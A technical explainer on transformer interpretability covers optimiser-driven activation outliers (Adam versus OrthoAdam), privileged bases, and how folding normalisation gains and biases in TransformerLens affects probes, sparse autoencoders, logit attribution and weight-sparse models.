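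So the outliers follow the axes in which the weights are stored, and they become large only when many layers share those axes. Adam fits this pattern because it scales the update to each stored weight separately. Elhage and colleagues thought Adam was the likely cause because it was the strongest remaining basis-dependent operation. They called this conclusion provisional because they hadn't trained a model with a different optimiser and couldn't rule out an unknown mechanism.

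### Changing the optimiser

In a transformer with only 12 million parameters, trained with Adam on simple children's stories, the kurtosis of the residual stream climbs past 100. With SGD and momentum, it stays near 3, but the same model takes about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared more optimisers on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. One of them, RMSProp, divides by the root of the average squared gradient, as Adam does, but doesn't average the gradient itself. The paper also introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes and rotates that step back. OrthoAdam keeps Adam's scaling but applies it along axes unrelated to the network's coordinates.

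All the models below used a modified softmax that lets an attention head's weights sum to less than one. Lower perplexity is better.

| Optimiser | Normalisation gain | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one scalar | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | one scalar | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times as long | one scalar | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times as long | one scalar | 3.2 | 33.4 |
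| OrthoAdam | one scalar | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| Adam | one per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

With a scalar gain, Adam produced large outliers, while OrthoAdam, which scales by the squared gradients in random axes instead of the network's own, produced none. This is strong evidence that Adam's scaling in the network's own axes causes the outliers. It is also a fairer comparison than the one with SGD, which needs a much longer schedule, because OrthoAdam trained for as many steps as Adam and reached nearly the same perplexity.

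The last row is the most relevant to foldable parameters. Replacing the scalar with one gain per coordinate brought the outliers back, although OrthoAdam doesn't favour the coordinate axes. After training, we could fold those gains into the next matrices, and the outliers would still be in the stream. Elhage and colleagues had found that removing per-channel gains doesn't remove the outliers. Both results make sense if Adam's scaling and per-channel gains can each produce outliers alone, so that preventing outliers requires removing both.

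The gradient derivation predicts that a vector of gains makes training depend on the axes, but not that it produces outliers this large. Kaul and colleagues ran SGD only with the scalar gain, so their results don't show whether a vector of gains would have the same effect under SGD.

One of their results, a kurtosis of 323 with OrthoAdam, a scalar gain and the ordinary softmax, doesn't fit the symmetry argument. Attention's softmax acts on token positions, so it can't single out axes in the residual stream. It could explain why some token gets a huge activation, but not why that activation lies along the coordinate axes. In a longer run with the same combination, the average kurtosis was 446 for the first token and 20 for the others. In a small Llama-style model, OrthoAdam made no difference without the modified softmax. Some other step in their training probably still favours the axes, and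 the modified softmax may only prevent the large activations that make this visible.

#### Models trained without outliers

Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters using both OrthoAdam and the modified softmax. The largest had an average kurtosis of 3.0 after the first token, compared with 352 for a conventionally trained model, and a perplexity of 13.3 instead of 13.4. The outliers are therefore not necessary for good performance. Preventing them also made the model easier to compress. Simply rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the conventional model's perplexity to about 3,578, but the new model's only to 13.6.

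Kaul and colleagues suggest that the outlier coordinates are an artefact of the optimiser and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the text. Their evidence is that the same coordinates are large whatever the input. But a model trained with outliers may rely on them, even if another model doesn't need them.

They also observe that the largest weights in a model belong to the outlier coordinates, such as the weights in the rows of the output matrices that write to them. Adam must have given those weights unusually large total updates. It is still unclear why Adam concentrates these updates on a few coordinates instead of producing a milder alignment across all coordinates.

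Other methods change the architecture instead. Kaul and colleagues describe a transformer block, proposed by He and colleagues in 2024, that removes the normalisation layers and strongly scales down what each branch adds to the stream. Softpick, a version of softmax that sets small attention weights to exactly zero, was the best of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested at 1.2 billion parameters. They note that its inventors reported smaller extreme activations in models of up to 340 million parameters. Their own tests measured only loss and benchmark scores, so they don't show whether that effect persists at the larger size.

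### Alignment where the architecture does single out axes

The residual stream aligns with its coordinate axes in a way that the architecture doesn't explain. Godfrey and colleagues studied layers where an activation function does privilege the axes, and tested whether this affects the trained network.

Their first experiment tests the symmetry itself. They trained small convolutional networks to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then changed the values entering one layer's ReLUs by applying either a random rotation or a random reordering with positive rescaling, which belongs to ReLU's intertwiner group. They froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. Over ten trials, the networks lost much less accuracy after reordering and rescaling than after rotation. Brown and colleagues had already shown in a similar experiment that rotations do lasting damage. This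 comparison shows that scrambling the values isn't enough to cause that damage.

This confirms that later layers can't undo a rotation, but it doesn't show that features lie along the axes. To test that more directly, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, which had started from different random weights, and trained only a connecting layer. When that layer could reorder and rescale channels but not mix them, the combined network lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. If each network's features lay at arbitrary angles to its axes, no reordering could have matched them this well. With an unrestricted affine connection, the drop in accuracy nearly vanished, so the features are only partly aligned with the axes.

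In the experiment on interpretable units described earlier, rotating away from the axes reduced their number in an ordinary ResNet-50, left it constant in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU on its residual outputs, and increased it in a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The last two networks have no activation function at the point of measurement. The experiment counted interpretable units with network dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues that checks how well the image regions where a unit is active match labelled concepts.

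The modified ResNet-50 is the fairest comparison, because it differs from the ordinary one mainly in the missing ReLU. However, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so their counts had less room to fall. That can't explain the rise in the ConvNeXt. The experiments support the view that an activation function draws features towards its axes, at least in image networks with ReLUs.

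Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out the effects of training, and mention that weight decay reduces the freedom to rescale. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights have length 4 and its outgoing weights length 1. Changing these to 2 and 2 can leave the function unchanged, but the sum of squares falls from 17 to 8, so weight decay pushes the weights towards the balanced version. Rotating the residual stream leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so weight decay does not push the weights towards any particular rotation.

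### Inferring alignment from architecture, and the reverse

An architecture that privileges a basis makes training more likely to align features with the axes of that basis, as in the ordinary ResNet-50. This alignment isn't guaranteed, since superposition can still spread features across many neurons.

A model without a privileged basis may also still align with its coordinates after training. To expect no alignment, we would need training to be unaffected by rotation too: the initial weights must have no preferred direction, the optimiser must treat all directions alike, and there must be no per-channel gains or other coordinatewise steps, such as dropout. Under these conditions, a trained model and its rotated copies are equally likely, so any alignment is a coincidence that shouldn't recur across runs. Standard language models violate at least two of these conditions because they use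 Adam and per-channel gains.

Alignment that recurs across runs is good evidence that something treated the coordinates separately, but that may have happened only during training. Elhage and colleagues could freely rotate their scalar-gain model even though it had large outliers along its axes. To test which changes of basis an architecture allows, we have to rotate the weights, compensate in the neighbouring matrices and compare the outputs. Measuring kurtosis can't replace this test, whether the value is high or low. For example, in a randomly initialized MLP layer, the values entering the GELUs have a kurtosis of about 3, although the GELUs allow no change of basis except reordering.

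## What an analyst can fold, and what changes afterwards

Many interpretability researchers fold a model's gains and biases before measuring anything, so that they have fewer separate parameters to reason about. TransformerLens automates this, and its older loading path, HookedTransformer, does it by default. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new path, TransformerBridge, which leaves the published weights unchanged unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. The developers intend to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version. Until then, two scripts that load the same model through different paths can record different values for an activation with the same name.

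### What TransformerLens does, and in which order

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists four operations that the function performs by default: folding the normalisation layers, centring the weights that write to the residual stream, centring the unembedding, and folding the value biases. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* shows the order for a model with LayerNorm:

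1. In each layer, fold the normalisation bias into the biases of the matrices that read it, then fold the gain into their columns.
2. Subtract from each row of those matrices the row's own mean.
3. Treat the last normalisation and the unembedding matrix in the same way.
4. Subtract the mean from everything that writes to the residual stream, including the embeddings.
5. Subtract the average row of the unembedding matrix from all its rows.
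6. Fold the value biases into the attention layer's output bias.

We have to fold the bias before the gain because the new bias, Wβ + b, uses the original W. In the earlier LayerNorm example, Wβ was (4, 8.5). If we had folded the gain (2, 0.5) into W first, the same multiplication would have given (6.5, 17.75).

Step 2 works because the normalised vector has mean zero, so adding the same number to every entry in a row doesn't change the output. Folding turned the first row of that example into (2, 1), and centring turns it into (0.5, −0.5). Both rows give −1 on the normalised vector (−1, 1). Centring the original row (1, 2) before folding in the gain would instead have produced (−1, 0.25) and an output of 1.25. The value biases come after step 1 because folding β adds a new term to them.

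A fifth operation, off by default, uses the freedom to change basis inside an attention head. It rewrites the value and output matrices so that the output matrix preserves lengths, and a head's internal vector then has the same length as the head's output. It also rebalances the query and key matrices. TransformerLens labels the method experimental, and the older code does not support it on models with rotary encoding, where the product of the query and key matrices depends on the distance between tokens.

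Some of these steps can't be applied to every model. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the library can fold the gain but must leave the weights uncentred. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* shows that the older path turns off steps 1 to 4 for OLMo 2, a language model whose normalisations follow the branches, as Gemma's extra ones do. The older path also skips step 5 for models that cap their output scores with a tanh. With a cap of 30, scores of 30 and 0 become 22.8 and 0. Subtracting 15 from both first gives 13.9 and −13.9, so the gap grows from 22.8 to 27.7.

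The same code does not fold gains in mixture-of-experts models and warns that they "can't be folded". This is a limit of the software, because the router and the input matrices of all the experts are all applied to the normalised vector, and the fold is exact if each of them absorbs the gain.

Folding still calls for caution when a model routes tokens to experts, because a rounding error can send a token to a different expert if two have nearly equal scores. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for Mixtral in half precision, the errors in the output scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It recommends either skipping weight processing or using higher precision.

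### Checking a fold

An analyst can check a fold by running the original and folded models on the same text in 64-bit arithmetic and comparing the log-probabilities of the next token. The raw scores, or logits, would differ after step 5 even if the fold were correct, because centring the unembedding lowers every token's score by the same amount at a given position. The softmax cancels this shift, so the log-probabilities still match. TransformerLens' documentation attributes the mismatch in logits to folding in general, but in exact arithmetic step 5 is the only default step that changes them. The analyst can also skip that step and compare logits directly.

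To distinguish bugs from rounding errors, TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends repeating a suspicious comparison in 64-bit arithmetic. If the difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, it came from rounding, and if it stays the same, there is a bug. For 32-bit arithmetic, the document reports typical differences below 0.00005 between the TransformerLens version of a model and the original, and treats 0.0001 or more as suspicious. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, differences up to 0.01 are normal.

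The folding must also use 64-bit arithmetic. vLLM's compression code, for instance, centres the embeddings in a chosen precision and then converts the result back to the stored weights' format. Converting those rounded weights to 64 bits afterwards would not recover the lost digits.

The developers suggest starting with a single token, then 5 to 10, then longer texts. Longer texts are necessary because a lone token's attention weight on itself is 1 whatever its score, so a mistake in the query or key matrices doesn't affect the output. The gains also have to differ from 1, or forgetting to fold them wouldn't change the output. If the comparison fails, switching off the four operations one at a time shows which is responsible.

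An analyst sometimes has to convert the stored gains before folding them. Some models store each gain minus one, so the code has to add 1 first. The conversion code in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* divides the stored gains by a million to undo the trick that had switched LayerNorm off. Without this division, folding the gains and deleting the normalisation would make the next matrices a million times too large.

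### Which recorded values change

An exact fold leaves the model's predictions, its loss and its attention patterns unchanged. Whether an activation inside the model changes depends on the step:

| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a normalisation gain and bias | the vector between the normalisation and the next matrices | the residual stream, queries, keys, values and neurons |
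| Centre the reading matrices | only the weights | every activation |
| Centre the writing weights | the stream and the branch outputs lose their mean | everything after each LayerNorm |
| Centre the unembedding | all logits at a position shift together | log-probabilities |
| Fold the value biases | the values and each head's output lose a constant | the attention layer's total output |

After the first step, a researcher who records the output of a normalisation layer in TransformerLens gets z instead of g ⊙ z + β, so outlier counts and kurtosis at that point change. For example, if we count any value with magnitude above 6 as an outlier, a coordinate of 0.9 with a gain of 10 is an outlier only before the fold, and a coordinate of 20 with a gain of 0.1 is an outlier only after it. Outliers in the residual stream aren't affected, since the gain acts only on the branch.

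Centring the writing weights changes the stream, including its length. For example, the vector (1, 7) has length 7.07, but its centred version (−3, 3) has length 4.24. The centred length is the better measure of what the layers receive, because every LayerNorm subtracts the mean. In an RMSNorm model the mean reaches the layers, so removing it would give the wrong length.

### Ranking coordinates by their weights

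Researchers sometimes judge how much a layer uses an input coordinate by the length of the corresponding column of its weight matrix W. Suppose the first column is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1, and the second is (3, 4), with length 5. The second coordinate then looks five times as important as the first. If the gains before this layer are 10 and 0.1, folding them into W changes the columns to (6, 8) and (0.3, 0.4), with lengths 10 and 0.5. The first coordinate then looks twenty times as important as the second.

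Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The folded lengths measure how much the layer's output changes when a coordinate of the normalised vector z changes by one unit. The original lengths measure this for a coordinate of g ⊙ z, the vector after the gain. The folded ranking is better for most questions about what the layer takes from the residual stream, because it covers the whole path from the normalised stream to the output. For questions about training, such as how weight decay has acted on the matrix, we need the original weights, because the optimiser updated those.

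We can't tell from either ranking which coordinate contributes more on real text. To find out, we multiply each column's length by the typical size of its activation. If z₁ is typically 0.02 and z₂ is typically 1, the contributions have lengths 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the second coordinate contributes more. The unfolded network gives the same result, since the coordinates after the gain are 0.2 and 0.1 and the columns have lengths 1 and 5.

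Folding also changes the cosine similarities between rows. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which might be the incoming weights of two neurons, are perpendicular. Folding in the gains 10 and 0.1 turns them into (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. If the coordinates of z vary independently and by equal amounts, the inputs to these two neurons are almost perfectly correlated, which is visible only in the folded weights. Cosine similarities between columns stay the same, except possibly in sign when a gain is negative, because folding only multiplies each column by a number.

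### Carrying a probe across a fold

A linear probe is a vector p that reads a property off an activation, for instance whether a sentence is in the past tense, by taking a dot product. A probe trained after the gain still works on the folded model if we multiply it by the gain:

p · (g ⊙ z) = (g ⊙ p) · z

With p = (1, 2), g = (10, 0.1) and z = (0.5, −1), the left side is (1, 2) · (5, −0.1) = 4.8. The right side is (10, 0.2) · (0.5, −1), which is also 4.8. If the normalisation has a bias β, we add the constant p · β to the probe's bias. To convert a probe from the folded model to the original, we divide each coordinate by its gain, which fails for any coordinate whose gain is zero.

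Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, convert the other way. Adding v after the gain has the same effect as adding v/g to z, so with the gains above, (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 10). Someone who used the same vector for both probing and steering would need two different vectors after the fold.

A probe retrained on folded activations generally won't equal the converted one, because most training methods penalise long probes, and p and g ⊙ p have different lengths. The difference between two classes' average activations, which is often used as a probe, also depends on the fold. With gains of 10 and 0.1, a difference of (1, 1) in the folded model becomes (10, 0.1) in the original. Applied to the original activations, which already include the gain, that second probe weights the coordinates of z by 100 and 0.01, while the folded model's probe weights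 them equally.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few interpretable features. An encoder turns the activation a into feature strengths f, and a decoder D rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(Ea + b) and â = Df + c

Feeding the autoencoder activations from a differently processed model can switch features off, because of the biases and the ReLU. Suppose a feature's encoder row is (1, 0) and its bias is −3. Its strength is 2 on the activation (5, −0.1) from the probe example, but 0 on the folded activation (0.5, −1).

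The conversion is exact for a gain and a normalisation bias. Replacing E with E diag(g) and b with b + Eβ leaves the feature strengths unchanged. Dividing each row of D by its gain and replacing c with (c − β)/g makes the decoder rebuild z. Training on z would give a different autoencoder, because the original training penalised the squared error after the gain. If the gains on z₁ and z₂ are 10 and 0.1, an error in z₁ adds 10,000 times as much to that loss as an equal error in z₂.

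Centring the writing weights causes more trouble, because it removes the mean from the stream and a feature may depend on that mean. For example, a feature with encoder row (0.8, 0.6) and bias −1 has strength 4 on the stream vector (1, 7) but 0 on the centred vector (−3, 3). No change to the encoder can fix this in general. An autoencoder trained on a centred stream, however, works on the original model if we subtract the mean from each activation first and add it back to the reconstruction.

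The library SAELens documents this hazard in *Training SAEs*, which says it is often best to turn off the centring of writing weights when loading the model for training. This advice is a precaution, not a report of a measured failure. SAELens also allows its autoencoders to run on models loaded without TransformerLens, where nothing is folded or centred, so it is easy to train on one version of a model and apply the result to another. The change of default in TransformerLens 3 adds another way for this mismatch to arise. Anyone who publishes an autoencoder should therefore state which processing steps were on, along with the layer it was trained for.

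### Attributing logits to components

Direct logit attribution splits a token's score among the components that write to the residual stream. If r is the divisor of the last normalisation and w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, a component that wrote c contributes

w · (g ⊙ c)/r

in a model with RMSNorm. Leaving out g can reverse the result. Let w = (1, 1), r = 1 and g = (10, 0.1), and suppose one head wrote (0.5, 0) and another wrote (0, 2). Their contributions are 5 and 0.2. Without the gain they would appear to be 0.5 and 2.

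This explains why TransformerLens recommends its compatibility mode for attribution and warns that raw weights give wrong results. Code that multiplies each component by the unembedding matrix gives correct contributions after folding, because the matrix then contains the gain g. On a raw model, the same code silently omits g, but including it explicitly gives the same answer as folding. For LayerNorm, we also subtract each component's mean, and the normalisation bias adds a constant w · β that belongs to no component. Holding r fixed is an approximation with either set of weights.

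Centring the unembedding is meant to change the attribution. A component that adds 3 to every token's score doesn't affect the prediction, and centring reduces its contribution to zero. Centring doesn't change the difference between two tokens' scores, so a researcher who attributes that difference doesn't need to decide whether to centre.

### Zeros survive a gain but not a rotation

Multiplying a column by a non-zero gain leaves its zeros at zero, so a diagonal fold doesn't change the number of non-zero weights. For example, a gain of 10 on the first column turns the row (1, 0) into (10, 0). A general rotation of a sparse matrix does change that number, as when rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71).

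OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses this property. The researchers trained small transformers on code while forcing most weights to zero, so that the remaining connections would form circuits a person can follow. They chose RMSNorm partly because they could fold all its gains into the attention and MLP weights without changing the number of non-zero weights. Folding LayerNorm's gain would also preserve that number, but folding its mean subtraction would increase it. For example, centring the column (5, 0, 0, 0) gives (3.75, −1.25, −1.25, −1.25), which has four non-zero weights instead of one.

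Their other reason was that they wanted zero to have a special meaning in the residual stream. RMSNorm leaves a zero coordinate at zero, whereas LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates from it.

Folding the gains isn't always exact in this architecture, because it also applies an operation called AbsTopK at many points, including directly after RMSNorm. AbsTopK keeps the k largest coordinates by magnitude, usually a quarter of them, and sets the others to zero. Moving the gains past it can change which coordinates it keeps, unless the gains all have the same size. With z = (1, 2), gains of 10 and 0.1 and k = 1, AbsTopK keeps the first coordinate if it comes after the gains and the second if it comes before. When the gains differ in size, folding is exact only where they come after AbsTopK or where there is no AbsTopK.

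The sparsity requirement also limits what can be folded, because a matrix that must stay mostly zero can absorb a gain but not a general rotation. These models therefore single out the axes of their residual stream even at points without AbsTopK, which makes it reasonable to study individual coordinates. The researchers found one, channel 1249, whose size tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The model averages this signal over the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute it and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. They also observed that the kurtosis of activations rises as the weights get sparser, which suggests that this kind of training aligns features more closely with the axes.

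*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. Folding a gain would change the size of such a weight, but the weight would still connect the same two coordinates. A rotation would spread it across many weights, so there would no longer be a single weight to explain.

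The OpenAI researchers also had to adapt linear maps to work across a normalisation. They trained these maps, called bridges, between the residual streams of a sparse and a dense model, but edited the sparse model after the normalisation's division. No fixed matrix can convert between values before and after the division, so they rescaled the bridges by the ratio of the two streams' root mean squares, averaged over a reference dataset. This conversion is approximate, unlike those for gains.

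### Every element at a glance

The fourth column of the table below lists the changes of basis that each element still allows at its own site after folding. "All" means every invertible matrix. If several elements act on the same vector, the only changes of basis left are those that each of them allows.

| Element | Where it sits | What absorbs it | Changes of basis it allows | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
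| Normalisation gain and bias | between the division and a branch's matrices | every matrix that reads the vector, and its bias | all | missing one reader changes the function |
| LayerNorm's mean subtraction | before the division | everything that writes to the stream | all | the recorded stream loses its mean, and zero weights fill in |
| Division in RMSNorm or LayerNorm | before each branch and at the end of the model | nothing | rotations, reflections and one shared scale | treating the divisor as constant is an approximation |
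| Division in GroupNorm | inside each group of coordinates | nothing | rotations within a group | the grouping stays fixed |
| Batch normalisation after training | after a convolution | that convolution | all | its constants don't fold forward past zero padding |
| LayerScale and ReZero | on a branch's output, before the addition | the branch's output matrix and bias | all | the next layer can't absorb them |
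| Row and column multipliers | on a weight matrix | that matrix | all | merging them early changes further training |
| Ordinary bias | after a matrix | nothing needs to, since it changes with the axes | all | rotate it together with the weights |
| Value bias | on the values in attention | the output bias | all | the attention weights must sum to one |
| Key bias | on the keys in attention | the softmax cancels it | all | it doesn't cancel with rotary encoding |
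| Rotary encoding | between the query and key matrices and the scores | nothing | one rotation and one scale per pair | learned rotations after it run on every input |
| Query and key gains | between a division and rotary encoding | nothing | quarter and half turns of a pair, if its gains differ in size | a matrix that replaces them must restore the original axes |
| Branch-output gain | between a division and the addition | nothing | reordering and sign flips, if the gains differ in size | the same name can refer to a foldable gain in another model |
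| ResScale | on the skip path | later matrices, but only without normalisation | with RMSNorm, reordering and sign flips, if the entries differ in size | a zero entry blocks the fold |
| Final gain with tied embeddings | before the unembedding | a separate copy of the matrix | reordering and sign flips, if the gains differ and there is no copy | folding into the shared matrix changes the input |
| ReLU | between two matrices | nothing | reordering and positive rescaling | the neurons have no common unit |
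| GELU and SiLU | between two matrices | nothing | reordering | features may still not align with neurons |
| Tanh and sigmoid | between two matrices | nothing | reordering and sign flips | for the sigmoid, the next bias must change too |
| Product in a gated MLP | between the two input matrices and the output matrix | nothing | the same reordering on both sides, with any non-zero rescaling of the linear side | the sign of a unit's output is a convention |
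| One gate per attention head | before the output matrix | nothing | all, within the head | the value bias may no longer fold |
| One gate per coordinate | before the output matrix | nothing | reordering and non-zero rescaling | a gate after the output matrix fixes the stream's axes |
| Dynamic Tanh | on the residual stream | the next matrices absorb its gain and bias, but not the tanh | reordering, sign flips and one shared scale | methods that rotate the stream need extra steps |
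| AdaLN gain | between a division and a branch's matrices | no fixed matrix | reordering and sign flips | a fold is right for only one value of the second input |
| Router scores | between the router's matrix and the experts | nothing | reordering the experts | rounding can change which expert runs |
| AbsTopK | at many points in weight-sparse transformers | nothing | reordering, sign flips and one shared scale | uneven gains can't move past it |
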